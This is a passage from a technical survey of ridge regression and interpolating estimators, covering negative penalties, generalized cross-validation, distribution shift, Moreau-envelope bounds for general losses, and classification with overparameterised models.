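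The leave-one-out formula remains exact for negative λ, and removing an observation never lowers the smallest eigenvalue of K, so a λ above the pole for the full data is also above the pole for every reduced data set. However, the reduced fits have poles further from zero, so their errors can look acceptable at a λ where the full fit breaks down. GCV can also mislead, because at the pole it tends to the finite value n(uᵀy)², where u is the eigenvector of K for its smallest eigenvalue, while the true test error is infinite. It is therefore safer to compute the smallest eigenvalue first and keep every candidate λ some distance above the pole.

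### How well the estimates track the true error

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that GCV finds the best penalty in the proportional regime, whatever its sign. They assume a linear model, feature variances between two fixed positive bounds, a coefficient vector of bounded length, and slightly more than four finite moments for the noise and the standardised features. Otherwise Σ and β are arbitrary. The gap between GCV(λ) and the true test error then tends to zero uniformly over any closed, bounded interval of λ above −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance, in a scaling that divides λ by n. Hastie and colleagues had earlier proved such a result for uncorrelated features and randomly oriented coefficients.

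Wu and Xu's effective penalty κ helps explain why this works. As n grows, 1 − tr L/n tends to λ/κ, so GCV multiplies the training error by (κ/λ)². In the limit, the true test error is also (κ/λ)² times the training error, and κ can be computed from the eigenvalues of K without knowing β or σ².

The 2021 paper illustrates the theorem with 6,000 observations, 12,000 mildly correlated features and a signal variance of 60. The best λ is negative when β lies along the direction of highest variance and positive when it lies along the direction of lowest variance. The GCV and leave-one-out curves follow the true error closely in both cases, but Patil and colleagues warn that convergence may be slow when the best penalty is near zero. The theorem also does not cover the long tails of vanishing variances that make overfitting benign.

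Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, extended the result to labels that are not exactly linear in the features, provided the mean squared departure from linearity tends to zero. His simulations show how much a negative penalty helps. They repeat the design of Kobak and colleagues with n = 100 and up to 4,000 features, and average over 100 training sets. The table converts λ to the usual scaling, and the test errors include a noise variance of 1.

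| Features | Average λ chosen by GCV | Test error, GCV | Test error, interpolator | Test error, best λ on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 92 | 1.528 | 11.046 | 1.394 |
| 200 | 138 | 1.364 | 2.091 | 1.340 |
| 500 | 171 | 1.267 | 1.333 | 1.248 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 1.192 | 1.193 | 1.182 |
| 2,000 | −72 | 1.142 | 1.141 | 1.136 |
| 4,000 | −453 | 1.118 | 1.129 | 1.116 |

GCV picks negative penalties where it should, but with 2,000 features they do not improve on the interpolator, and with 4,000 they lower the test error by only 1 per cent. Positive penalties matter far more when p is close to n, where GCV is also least accurate.

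The grid may slightly understate the gain. With 4,000 features, the grid stopped at −567 and the best values on it averaged −498, so the best penalty often lay at or beyond the edge. Wu and Xu's formula gives a best penalty near −870, but using that value would lower the error by only about 0.002 more.

### Test data from a different source

Cross-validation estimates the error on new data from the same source as the training data. In 2024 Patil and colleagues studied how the best λ changes when the new data come from a different source. They considered covariate shift, where the feature covariance changes from Σ to Σ₀ and the coefficients stay the same, and regression shift, where the coefficients change.

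If β is equally likely to point in any direction, covariate shift does not change the best penalty, which is pσ²/r² for every test covariance Σ₀. The Bayesian argument for this penalty holds under any weighting of the directions, so GCV on the training data still selects the right penalty.

A fixed β is different. Suppose the training features are uncorrelated with unit variance, so that the best λ for the original source is positive. Let T be the average variance of the test features. With p > n, the best λ for the new source is negative if

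βᵀΣ₀β > T(‖β‖² + σ²(γ/(γ − 1))³).

The left side is the variance of the signal in the test data. One of the paper's examples has 1.5 features per observation and ‖β‖² = 0.5, with β lying equally along the most and the least variable directions of the test features, which have average variance 1. The signal variance is then 0.83 and the right side is 0.5 + 27σ², where σ² is the noise variance. So σ² must be below about 0.012, and the example uses 0.01. With ten features per observation, the factor 27 falls to 1.4 and σ² could be as large as 0.24. As before, enlarging the learned part of β makes up for some of the part outside the row space, because the two are correlated in the shifted data.

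Under regression shift, the best λ can be negative even if the training coefficients have no preferred direction and there are more observations than features. For example, suppose the test coefficients are twice the training coefficients. With little noise, least squares recovers the training coefficients almost exactly, so its estimates are about half the size they should be for the test data, and a negative penalty enlarges them.

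This has limited practical use, because the training data contain no information about how the coefficients will change. Patil and colleagues derive the best λ for a known shift but do not offer a way to choose it from data. A labelled sample from the new source would make that choice possible.

They also tested the effect on the handwritten digits that Kobak and colleagues had used, again with 64 training images but with 1,000 random Fourier features. They removed some digits from the test set and left the training data unchanged. Their values of λ are those in the last column divided by n.

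| Digits removed from the test set | Best λ, their scaling | Best λ, usual scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 31 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 | −31 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 | 92 |

The best penalty falls steadily over the first four rows and then jumps to its highest value. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the ones, which the model predicts unusually well, weakens the alignment between signal and features. Another cause may be that removing middle digits leaves test labels further from the training average, which favours less shrinkage in any case. The experiment shows that a shift can change the sign of the best penalty on real inputs, but it does not show that a larger shift makes the penalty more negative.

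### The barrier at the smallest eigenvalue

λ cannot go below the pole, however good the error estimate. Wu and Xu and the 2021 theorem used a limit of −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance, which is safe but often too cautious. The 2024 paper uses the exact limit, the λ at which the denominator M in Wu and Xu's risk formula reaches zero. In the earlier example with two variances, the cautious limit is −0.17 and the exact one is −0.23, with λ divided by n. The best penalty can lie below the cautious limit, as Patil and colleagues found in a low-noise design with ten features per observation.

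In the example with 10,000 tail features, the implicit ridge c is 10, and the eigenvalues of the tail's contribution to K range from about 8.1 to 12.1. Cancelling the implicit ridge would take λ = −10, but the estimator breaks down at about λ = −8.1. For m tail features of equal variance v, the distance between c and the smallest eigenvalue is about 2v√(mn) − vn, or roughly 2√(n/m) as a fraction of c. Reducing that fraction tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many features.

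When the data are noisy, the best penalty is usually well short of the pole. Let b = c + λ be the shrinkage that remains. Shrinking the signal adds an error of about (b/‖h‖²)² times the signal variance, and fitting noise in the tail adds σ²n Σμᵢ²/b², with the sum taken over the tail. Lowering b reduces the first error and raises the second, but their product does not depend on b. Their smallest sum is therefore proportional to σ, whereas the unavoidable error from estimating one coefficient is only σ²/n. With σ² = 0.1, the best λ is about −4, so b is near 6 and the two errors are each about 0.003.

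### Gradient descent with a negative shift

Zhao proposed in July 2026 to get past the barrier by stopping an iteration before it converges. Each step adds a multiple of β to the usual gradient update, which pushes the coefficients away from zero:

β ← β + η[Xᵀ(y − Xβ) + νβ], starting from β = 0.

Let t be the step size η times the number of steps. For small steps, the coefficient b along a direction with singular value s changes at the rate s·uᵀy − (s² − ν)b. Solving this equation shows that the path multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

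f = s²/(s² − ν) · (1 − e^(−(s² − ν)t)).

If ν is below s² and t grows without limit, the exponential vanishes and f becomes the factor for ridge with penalty −ν. The ridge factor has a pole at s² = ν, but the stopped path does not. When s² equals ν, the terms proportional to the coefficient cancel, so the coefficient grows at a constant rate and f = νt. When s² is smaller than ν, the coefficient grows exponentially, but only until the iteration stops. ν can therefore exceed the smallest eigenvalue of K, or even all of them.

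The path need not expand the weakest directions most, as a negative ridge penalty does. Its factor f exceeds one exactly when t > log(s²/ν)/(s² − ν). This threshold falls as s² rises, so the factor exceeds one first in the strongest directions, and a well-chosen stopping time keeps it below one in the weak ones.

The 10,000-feature example shows how much this can help. If the signal feature has squared length 100 over the training set, the largest eigenvalue of K is about 110, and Zhao's recommended setting becomes ν = 110 and t = 0.01. The table uses 10 as a typical tail eigenvalue and σ² = 0.1.

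| Estimator | Factor, strong direction | Factor, typical tail direction | Approximate excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Ridge with the best λ, about −4 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 0.007 |
| Stopped path | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

The factor of 1.10 restores the signal that the interpolator loses. The tail directions fit only about a sixth of the noise they otherwise would.

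Zhao's first theorem covers Gaussian features with a few strong directions of equal variance and a long flat tail. In one example, the tail has about n^(1+ζ) features of variance n^(−ζ), with ζ between 0 and 1, and the signal lies entirely in the strong directions. The stopped path has excess risk at most of order n^(−ζ), while the best negative ridge penalty gives excess risk at least of order n^(−ζ/2). With any positive penalty, the excess risk does not shrink to zero as n grows.

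This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because simpler corrections also work when all the strong directions have the same variance. In the 10,000-feature example, multiplying the interpolator by 1.1 also restores the signal and gives an excess risk of about 0.002. A single ordinary gradient step of size 0.01, with no shift, does as well as the stopped path. Zhao acknowledges both points.

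The second theorem covers strong directions with different variances, for which no single rescaling is right. Here the shift equals the implicit ridge c. The path stopped at t recovers a share 1 − e^(−xt) of the signal in a direction that contributes x to the eigenvalues of K, and a typical tail direction has a factor of ct. With c = 10 and two directions contributing 100 and 30, the interpolator recovers 91 and 75 per cent of their signals, while the path stopped at t = 0.08 recovers almost 100 and 91 per cent, with a tail factor of 0.8. Like the first theorem, this one requires a clear gap between strong and weak directions.

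### Simulations of the stopped path

Zhao's simulations use up to 380 training observations and about 30,000 tail features, with the implicit ridge comparable to the strong directions. Zhao tuned every method on the exact risk. At n = 380 with three equal strong directions, ridge regression with the best negative penalty had 4.1 times the excess risk of the stopped path, and the best positive method had 10.6 times. With unequal strong directions, these ratios fell to 1.9 and 6.1, and the rescaled interpolator had a ratio of 1.7.

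A second set of simulations, with n = 100 and 500 or 1,000 features, used a separate validation sample to choose all settings. The stopped path had the lowest test error in all 16 designs, including those with no gap in the spectrum. Its root-mean-square error was on average 0.082 lower than that of gradient descent without a negative shift. In the design closest to the theory, with 1,000 features and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the errors were 0.808 for non-negative ridge penalties, 0.701 for non-positive ones and 0.608 for the stopped path.

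The validation sample in those simulations had 500 observations, five times as many as the training sample. An analyst with 600 labelled observations would normally train on most of them, and the comparison does not show how the methods would rank in that case. A small validation sample would also make it harder to choose both the shift and the stopping time. All the data are synthetic, so nobody has yet shown the same gains on real labels.

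### A smaller positive penalty under another name

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, recommend negative regularisation for small data sets whose inputs have been compressed to a few features. Unlike in the rest of the literature, there are fewer features than observations, and the signal may lie in the weak directions. In this setting, the theory rules out a negative best λ for in-distribution prediction, and Kim and Oh agree that their population argument gives no reason to use one.

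Their claim is about adjusting an existing positive penalty τ₀ by an amount λ. The automatic search keeps the total penalty, τ₀ + λ, above zero, so a negative λ means a smaller positive penalty. A negative λ helps when τ₀ is too large for the data, and the derivative of the risk at λ = 0 gives the exact condition. In one simulation with τ₀ = 0.2, the best λ was −0.196, which made the total penalty 0.004.

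Kim and Oh choose the adjustment that minimises the training error plus 2σ²/n for each effective degree of freedom, which requires knowing σ². On real inputs with simulated labels, this lowered the root-mean-square error by 7 to 50 per cent compared with a search restricted to non-negative adjustments. The gains were largest for low noise and signals in weak directions. They measure how badly the baseline penalty τ₀ suited the data, because the restricted search could not go below τ₀. Ordinary cross-validation over all positive penalties could have chosen the same total penalties as Kim and Oh's method.

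By contrast, test error rose as the penalty fell in the one experiment that takes the total penalty below zero. With twelve features and a pole at −0.021, the error was 0.148 at a penalty of 0.05, 0.150 at zero, 0.152 at −0.005 and 0.477 at −0.018. This agrees with Hoerl and Kennard's theorem.

### What a search over positive penalties gives up

When the best λ is negative, a search over positive values that extends close to zero ends up near the interpolator. Compared with the interpolator, a negative penalty can lower the risk by at most the interpolator's squared bias, because lowering λ always increases the variance as long as λ stays above the pole.

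If the signal lies mainly along the leading direction, an analyst can estimate this bound from K. The lost share of the signal, c/(‖h‖² + c), is roughly the average of K's small eigenvalues divided by its largest. If that ratio is one tenth, a negative penalty can reduce prediction error by at most about 1 per cent of the signal variance. The actual reduction is usually much smaller. In Shinkyu's simulation with 4,000 features, the bound is about 0.08, and the penalty chosen by GCV reduced the error by 0.011.

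Zhao varied the implicit ridge at n = 200 to see where the gains disappear. When it was far below the variances of the strong directions, the best positive penalty had only 1.05 times the risk of the stopped path, because there was almost no shrinkage to undo. When it was far above them, the signal was lost in the tail and all methods did about equally badly. The gains were largest when the implicit ridge was somewhat below the variance of the weakest strong direction. On a spectrum falling like 1/i with 500 features, ridge had an error of 0.391 when restricted to non-positive penalties and 0.378 when restricted to non-negative ones.

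Including negative candidates adds almost no computation, since one eigendecomposition of K gives GCV at every λ. A reasonable search runs from large positive values down to perhaps half the distance from zero to the pole. If GCV is still falling at that lower end, the implicit ridge is probably shrinking the signal heavily, and a method that treats strong and weak directions differently will likely help more than a penalty closer to the pole.

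## Exact fits judged by other losses, 2020 to 2025

The results on exact fits so far use squared test error. An analyst may care more about the typical size of an error, a high quantile, or getting a sign right, and may also train with a different loss. The training loss makes no difference if the fit is exact, but whether that fit is close to the best possible can depend on the test loss.

### Every loss has the same exact fits

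All five losses in the earlier table have the same interpolators, and under each loss the ridge solution converges to the minimum-norm interpolator as the penalty shrinks to zero. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, proved that training without a penalty gives the same interpolator if it reaches zero training loss and the coefficients end in the row space.

Gradient descent from zero stays in the row space under any loss, because the gradient of the total loss is −Σᵢ ℓ′(rᵢ)xᵢ. The choice of loss changes only the weights ℓ′(rᵢ), which affect the path and speed of descent. If the tail features dominate, so that K is close to cI, each residual shrinks almost independently, at a rate of cℓ′(r) for small steps. Under the square loss, residuals decay exponentially, so stopping early, near interpolation, leaves each at the same fraction of its starting value. Under the absolute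 loss, a residual that starts at r shrinks at a constant speed and reaches zero after a time ∣r∣/c, so stopping early fits the small residuals exactly and reduces each large one by the same amount.

Some losses make it harder to reach zero training loss. Tukey's loss has zero slope beyond its cutoff κ, so when K is close to cI, gradient descent from zero makes almost no progress on a label larger than κ. The slope of the absolute loss never shrinks, so with a fixed step size the residuals keep jumping across zero, and the method converges only if the steps shrink. As under the square loss, the limit depends on the starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with classification losses on separable data, where gradient descent converges to the same direction from every starting point.

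### One predictor, many test losses

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises the average training loss for the square, absolute and Huber losses. These losses generally have different best predictors on new data, and one coefficient vector cannot be close to all of them. Shamir concluded that overfitting that is benign under one loss generally cannot be benign under a loss with a different best predictor.

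To find out which predictor the interpolator approaches, he allowed a fixed number of head features with almost any distribution, plus a tail so high-dimensional that the tail parts of different observations are nearly perpendicular. Let H be the matrix of head features and tᵢ the squared length of observation i's tail part. K is then close to HHᵀ + D, where D is the diagonal matrix of the tᵢ, and the interpolator's head coefficients are close to

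(I + HᵀD⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀD⁻¹y.

The earlier approximation, with cI in place of D, is the case in which all the tᵢ are equal. As n grows, the identity matrix becomes negligible, leaving weighted least squares on the head features, with weight 1/tᵢ on observation i. Least squares estimates a conditional mean, so if the mean of the label is linear in the head features, the interpolator learns it whatever the training loss. The theorem needs a very wide tail, with p growing faster than n³ log p in Shamir's main example, whereas benign overfitting with Gaussian features only needs p to grow faster than n.

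### Skewed noise

Shamir's example for the absolute loss has a single head feature, always equal to 1, with a true coefficient of 1. The interpolator's coefficient on this feature tends to 1 plus the mean of the noise, while the expected absolute error is smallest when the coefficient is 1 plus the median of the noise.

Suppose the noise is an exponential variable minus its mean of 1. The label itself is then an exponential variable with mean 1, and a constant prediction a has an expected absolute error of

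a − 1 + 2e^(−a).

The interpolator predicts the mean, a = 1, which gives an expected absolute error of 2/e, or 0.736. The best prediction is the median, a = ln 2, where the error is also ln 2, or 0.693, and more data does not close this gap.

The pinball loss multiplies positive residuals by τ and negative ones by −(1 − τ). *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves that the loss's expected value is smallest at the τ-quantile. But the loss is zero only when the residual is zero, so an exact fit again gives the mean. The table uses the exponential labels.

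| Test loss | Best constant prediction | Expected loss at the best | Expected loss of the interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, r²/2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Huber, cutoff 1 | 0.841 | 0.354 | 0.365 |
| Absolute | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.736 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 0.368 |

An absolute error 6 per cent above the minimum may be tolerable. But an analyst who trains for the 90th percentile and fits the data exactly gets a loss 60 per cent above the minimum, and 37 per cent of new labels exceed the prediction instead of the intended 10 per cent.

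The problem disappears when the noise is symmetric. The slopes of the absolute and log-cosh losses never exceed 1 in absolute value, so replacing the true β with the interpolator changes the expected test loss by at most the square root of the excess risk. When overfitting is benign under the square loss, the interpolator's test losses therefore approach those of β. With symmetric noise, β is also the best predictor for every convex, symmetric loss. In the earlier example with 10,000 tail features and σ² = 1, the interpolator's expected absolute error is 0.808 if features and noise are Gaussian, against a minimum of 0.798.

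A nonlinear output causes a similar mismatch even under the square loss. Suppose the model's output function leaves positive values of xᵀβ unchanged and halves negative ones, as in some neural networks. Suppose also that the true coefficients are zero and the labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Fitting a label of −1 exactly requires xᵀβ = −2, so the interpolator in effect averages 1 and −2. Its constant coefficient tends to −0.5 and its prediction to −0.25, whereas the best prediction is 0. Shamir proved that only a linear output function avoids this bias for every zero-mean noise distribution.

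An exact fit can also fail under these losses when there are only a few inputs. Karhadkar and colleagues proved a lower bound for smooth interpolators that covers every loss ∣r∣ᵃ with a ≥ 1, including the absolute loss.

### The Moreau envelope

The Moreau envelope of a loss is a smoothed version of it. For a smoothing parameter θ > 0,

ℓ_θ(r) = min over z of [ℓ(z) + θ(r − z)²].

The smoothed loss at a residual r is the minimum over z of the loss at z plus θ times the squared distance from r to z. A small θ penalises distance only lightly, so it smooths the loss heavily.

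Moving a residual r towards zero reduces the absolute loss by 1 per unit, while the penalty θd² for moving a distance d grows at rate 2θd. The sum of the loss and the penalty therefore falls until d = 1/(2θ) or the residual reaches zero. If ∣r∣ ≤ 1/(2θ), the residual moves all the way to zero and the minimum total is θr². Otherwise it stops short of zero and the minimum total is ∣r∣ − 1/(4θ). This envelope of the absolute loss is 2θ times Huber's loss with cutoff 1/(2θ), so at θ = ½ it is exactly Huber's loss with cutoff 1.

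For the square loss r², the best z is θr/(1 + θ) and the envelope is θr²/(1 + θ), so smoothing only rescales the loss.

The envelope appears in regression because the tail features can move the training residuals. If the tail part of K is cI, changing the training predictions by a vector d takes tail coefficients with a squared norm of ‖d‖²/c. Suppose the head features leave residuals rᵢ. With a penalty of λ, the tail then moves each one to the point zᵢ that minimises

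ℓ(zᵢ) + (λ/2c)(rᵢ − zᵢ)².

The minimum is the envelope at θ = λ/(2c). Training on all the features with the loss ℓ is therefore equivalent to training on the head features alone with the envelope of ℓ. For the absolute loss, this is Huber regression on the head features with a cutoff of c/λ.

In the exponential example, the penalty now determines whether the prediction is closer to the mean or the median. The table uses this approximation for training with the absolute loss, assuming that n is much larger than c and λ and that the tail is wide enough for fitted noise to be harmless.

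| Penalty λ | Labels fitted exactly | Prediction | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.736 |
| c/2 | 95% | 0.948 | 0.723 |
| c | 84% | 0.841 | 0.704 |
| 2c | 50% | 0.734 | 0.694 |

Under the square loss, the risk curve is flat in such benign conditions, so stopping short of an exact fit does not reduce the risk. Under the absolute loss, a penalty of c removes three quarters of the interpolator's excess error, although the model still fits 84 per cent of the labels exactly. The influence of small and moderate labels depends on their distance, as under the square loss, but the influence of the largest labels is capped.

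As λ falls to zero, so does θ, and the penalty for moving a residual goes to zero too. Every residual then moves to the nearest point where the loss is zero, and the envelope divided by θ tends to the squared distance to that point. If a regression loss is zero only at r = 0, that squared distance is r², whatever its shape elsewhere. This also explains why exact fits estimate a mean.

### Bounds for general losses

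The envelope is also the main tool in a general bound on test error. In 2022 Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, considered Gaussian features and labels that depend on a few directions of the features, in any way whatever, plus independent noise. Let c be the total variance of the features after removing those few directions, and write B = ‖β̂‖√(c/n). Apart from lower-order terms, with high probability and for every coefficient vector at once,

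expected test value of ℓ_θ ≤ average training value of ℓ + θB².

The inequality bounds the smoothed loss ℓ_θ on new data in terms of the original loss on the training data and the norm of the fit. It doesn't require a formula for the fitted model, so it applies to any training method. Getting from ℓ_θ back to a loss of interest depends on how much smoothing changes the loss.

For the square loss, the envelope is θ/(1 + θ) times the loss. Dividing by this factor gives a bound of (1 + 1/θ)T + (1 + θ)B², where T is the average training loss. Minimising over θ gives (√T + B)². Zhou and colleagues proved this bound for linear models in 2021, but the version here does not assume that the mean of the label is linear in the features.

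If the slope of the loss never exceeds M, smoothing lowers the loss by at most M²/(4θ), and the best θ gives a test loss of at most T + MB. The classical argument for such losses gives a bound of T + 2MB. For the absolute loss, M is 1.

An interpolator has T = 0 under every loss, so the absolute loss also gives a bound on its Huber loss. With cutoff 1/(2θ), the expected Huber loss is at most B²/2. As θ goes to zero, the cutoff grows without limit and this becomes the square-loss bound, E r² ≤ B². An exact fit therefore has the same guarantee on its squared error whether it was trained with the absolute loss or the square loss.

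These bounds differ in tightness. Under benign conditions, the interpolator's B² tends to the noise variance, which is 1 in the exponential example. The table compares the limits.

| Test loss | Bound for an exact fit | Interpolator | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Huber, cutoff 1 | 0.500 | 0.365 | 0.354 |
| Absolute | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.693 |

Only the square-loss bound matches the best possible value, so only that bound proves the fit near-optimal. Zhou and colleagues used it to prove consistency for regression. Under essentially the benign conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, the ratio of the interpolator's squared test error to that of the best linear predictor tends to 1. Their result also allows the label to be a nonlinear function of the features, with noise that varies from one input to another.

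The 2022 argument needs a formula for the envelope, or at least a bound on the effect of smoothing. In 2023 Zhou, Dai and colleagues, in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, replaced this with a condition that is easier to check. If the square root of the loss has a slope of at most √h, then, again apart from lower-order terms,

test loss ≤ (√T + √h · B)².

The square root of r² is ∣r∣, so the square loss has h = 1. Any non-negative loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1 has h = ½, which covers the Huber, log-cosh and Tukey losses in the earlier table. The absolute loss does not qualify, because √∣r∣ is infinitely steep at zero. The theorem applies to Tukey's loss even though it is not convex, and bounds the test loss of any fit, including one at a poor local minimum.

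The 2023 paper also shows how to find the test loss for which an exact fit is near-optimal. The loss follows from how large a norm the tail needs to complete the fit. In phase retrieval, the data record only the size of xᵀβ and not its sign, so the tail must move each prediction ŷ to the nearer of y and −y, and the loss is (∣ŷ∣ − y)². If the model instead outputs max(0, ŷ) and some labels are zero, any negative ŷ fits a zero label, so the loss is max(0, ŷ)² for those labels and (ŷ − y)² for positive ones. The interpolator minimises this loss, not the ordinary squared error of the output, (max(0, ŷ) − y)². In both cases the loss is the squared distance from ŷ to the nearest value that fits the label exactly, as in the envelope calculation, and Zhou and colleagues proved consistency for it under the benign conditions.

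### Tails that vary with the signal

All these bounds assume Gaussian features, whose tail parts have almost the same length for every observation. If the lengths vary with the signal, the weights 1/tᵢ in Shamir's limit can change the target even under the square loss.

In his example, a single head feature x is uniform on an interval centred on zero, the label is eˣ, and the tail variance of each observation is proportional to its label. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of 1.10 and a squared test error of 1.41. The weights cancel the label exactly, so the interpolator's coefficient tends to zero, which is the mean of x divided by a positive number. Its test error tends to 1.81, the error from always predicting zero. The features are uncorrelated and have a textbook benign spectrum. The example requires a nonlinear mean, because with a linear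 one the weights would not affect the limit.

The 2023 paper uses the same idea to construct an example that violates the Gaussian bound. The head feature x is standard normal, the tail is Gaussian noise multiplied by 1 + ∣x∣, and the label is (1 + ∣x∣)². The formula for Gaussian features with the same covariance would put the interpolator's squared test error at no more than about 12.9, but every linear predictor on these data has an error of at least about 19.6. A weighted version of the bound still holds, with each squared error divided by the square of the tail's scale, here (1 + ∣x∣)². To check for the problem, an analyst can remove the leading principal components from the training inputs, compute the squared lengths of what remains, and see whether those lengths vary with the labels.

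Changing the norm does not make interpolators estimate the median. For interpolators that minimise an ℓₐ norm with a > 1, Barzilai and Shamir showed that the norm the tail coefficients need to fit a residual vector is nearly proportional to the vector's Euclidean length, even with non-Gaussian features. Least squares therefore still determines the head coefficients. Their ℓ₁ counterexample has a different target, which is even more sensitive to outliers than that of the square loss.

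### Classification

In classification the labels are +1 or −1, and the test loss counts wrong signs. As in regression, an exact fit to these labels minimises more than one training loss, including the square loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ). But the hinge loss is zero whenever yŷ ≥ 1, so it has many more zero-loss fits than the square loss. The one with the smallest norm is the hard-margin support vector machine, and gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches its direction.

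Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that with enough features, the support vector machine fits every training label exactly, with yŷ = 1. It is then the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels, and the hinge, logistic and square losses all lead to the same classifier. For Gaussian features with equal variances, this holds with probability at least 1 − 2/n when there are more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features, or about 4,700 for n = 100.

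The test loss still matters a great deal. Suppose the features are Gaussian and the signal is a single feature with unit variance and a coefficient of 1. Let S be the coefficient that the fit gives this feature, and N the standard deviation of everything else in the prediction. Then

squared excess risk = (1 − S)² + N²,

share of wrong signs = ½ − (1/π) arctan(S/N).

Low squared error requires S close to 1 and N close to 0. Predicting the sign correctly only requires N to be small compared with S, so heavy shrinkage does no harm if it shrinks S and N by the same factor.

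Muthukumar and colleagues compared squared error with the share of wrong signs for a family of spectra. One case has n^1.5 features, of which n^0.5 are strong and together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. As n grows, the interpolator succeeds on both measures if q is below 0.5 and fails on both if q is above 0.75. Between these values, its squared error is no better than that of predicting zero, but its share of wrong signs tends to zero. In this range the implicit ridge shrinks the signal almost to zero, but what remains is still large compared with the noise.

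A negative penalty can also make squared error much better but classification slightly worse. In the earlier example with a million tail features, the interpolator kept a quarter of the signal, and a penalty of −270 cut its excess risk under squared error to about a tenth of its value. By the formula above, the interpolator gets the sign of the signal wrong on about 1.0 per cent of new inputs. The penalty raises this to about 1.6 per cent because it expands the fitted noise more than the signal.

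For losses that fall off more slowly than the logistic loss, such as 1/(1 − z)ᵐ for negative z = −yŷ, gradient descent does not lead to the support vector machine. Lai and Muthukumar (2025), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, showed that it still ends up close in direction to the minimum-norm interpolator. For a general class of convex losses and independent features with light tails, the distance between the two solutions, each scaled to unit length, is with high probability at most a constant times the larger of √(n/R₀) and n/r₀, where r₀ and R₀ are the effective ranks of the whole spectrum. An exact match for these slower losses requires the label vector to be an eigenvector of K, which random data almost never satisfy. In simulations with 100 observations and 1,000 to 5,000 features of equal variance, the distances stayed below the bound.

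This equivalence is weaker than the one for regression. It covers only the direction of the coefficient vector, since the classification losses never reach zero and the coefficients grow without limit. It also needs r₀ to be much larger than n, which makes the implicit ridge much larger than the contribution of any single covariance direction to K. The interpolator then keeps almost none of the signal, so its squared error is poor. For the spectra on which all these classification losses agree, an exact fit can therefore be a good classifier but not a good regression estimate.

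Classification also has a less demanding target, because only the signs of the predictions need to be right. Shamir proved that on his head-and-tail data, the support vector machine's head coefficients minimise a weighted squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ)² divided by the squared tail length. The squared hinge loss is again the squared distance to the nearest zero-loss prediction. The minimiser of the weighted loss often has the right signs even where its values are wrong. For example, overfitting is benign if the head features come from a suitable mixture of symmetric distributions and a fixed share of labels, less than half, is flipped at random. In their 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues proved consistency for the squared hinge loss with Gaussian features, using the same calculation as for the square loss.

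### Heavy-tailed noise

Analysts usually choose the absolute, Huber or Tukey loss because they expect outliers, but there is little theory of exact fits to data with outliers. Existing results allow fairly heavy tails only under the square loss. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) proves that the minimum-norm interpolator is benign under essentially the same conditions as with Gaussian data if the noise has slightly more than four finite moments and the features have about log n. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting with heavy-tailed features, a separate problem from heavy-tailed noise. The general bounds of 2022 and 2023 assume that the fourth moment of the loss is not much larger than the fourth power of its mean. For the square loss, this requires noise with eight finite moments, though a variant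 of the concentration result they use needs only slightly more than two.

None of these results covers noise with infinite variance. The squared test error is then infinite for every predictor, so comparing fits would require another loss, such as the absolute loss. Suppose the noise is symmetric and the chance that it exceeds t falls like t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. The mean then exists and equals the median, so the interpolator still has the right target. But Σεᵢ² grows like n^(2/α) instead of n. By the earlier approximations, the squared error from noise fitted in the tail is about Σεᵢ²/R*, so an exact fit would need R* to be much larger than n^(2/α). For α = 1.5 and n = 10,000, n^(2/α) is about 215,000, compared with 10,000 for noise with finite variance.

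The interpolator would also estimate the head less accurately than a median regression on the head features. It averages the labels, and the error of an average of such noise shrinks only like n^(1/α − 1), or n^(−1/3) for α = 1.5, while the error of the median regression shrinks like n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000 these rates are 0.046 and 0.010. The calculation suggests that, if the tail is wide enough, exact fits can still work when the noise has infinite variance, but without the accuracy that is the reason to choose a robust loss. A proof would have to control the largest labels, which dominate Σεᵢ², and would need a tighter bound for the absolute loss than T + B, since B grows without limit here.

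## Exact error formulas for penalised regression with a general loss, 2013 to 2026

When the penalty is nonzero, or n exceeds p, the residuals do not vanish and the choice of loss changes the coefficients. Zhou and colleagues bound the test error of such fits but do not give its value, so their bounds cannot be used to rank two losses or find the best λ. Papers since 2013 have derived the value in the limit where n and p grow in proportion, under strong assumptions about the inputs.

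### Where the ridge calculation stops

Random matrix theory settles ridge regression because the estimator is an explicit function of XᵀX, whose eigenvalues it describes. Under a general loss, the gradient vanishes when Σᵢ ℓ′(rᵢ)xᵢ = λβ̂. This can be written as a weighted ridge formula,

β̂ = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWy,

where W is diagonal with entries ℓ′(rᵢ)/rᵢ. The weights depend on the residuals, which depend on β̂ and therefore on X. Standard results about the eigenvalues of XᵀWX need weights that are independent of X, so they do not apply.

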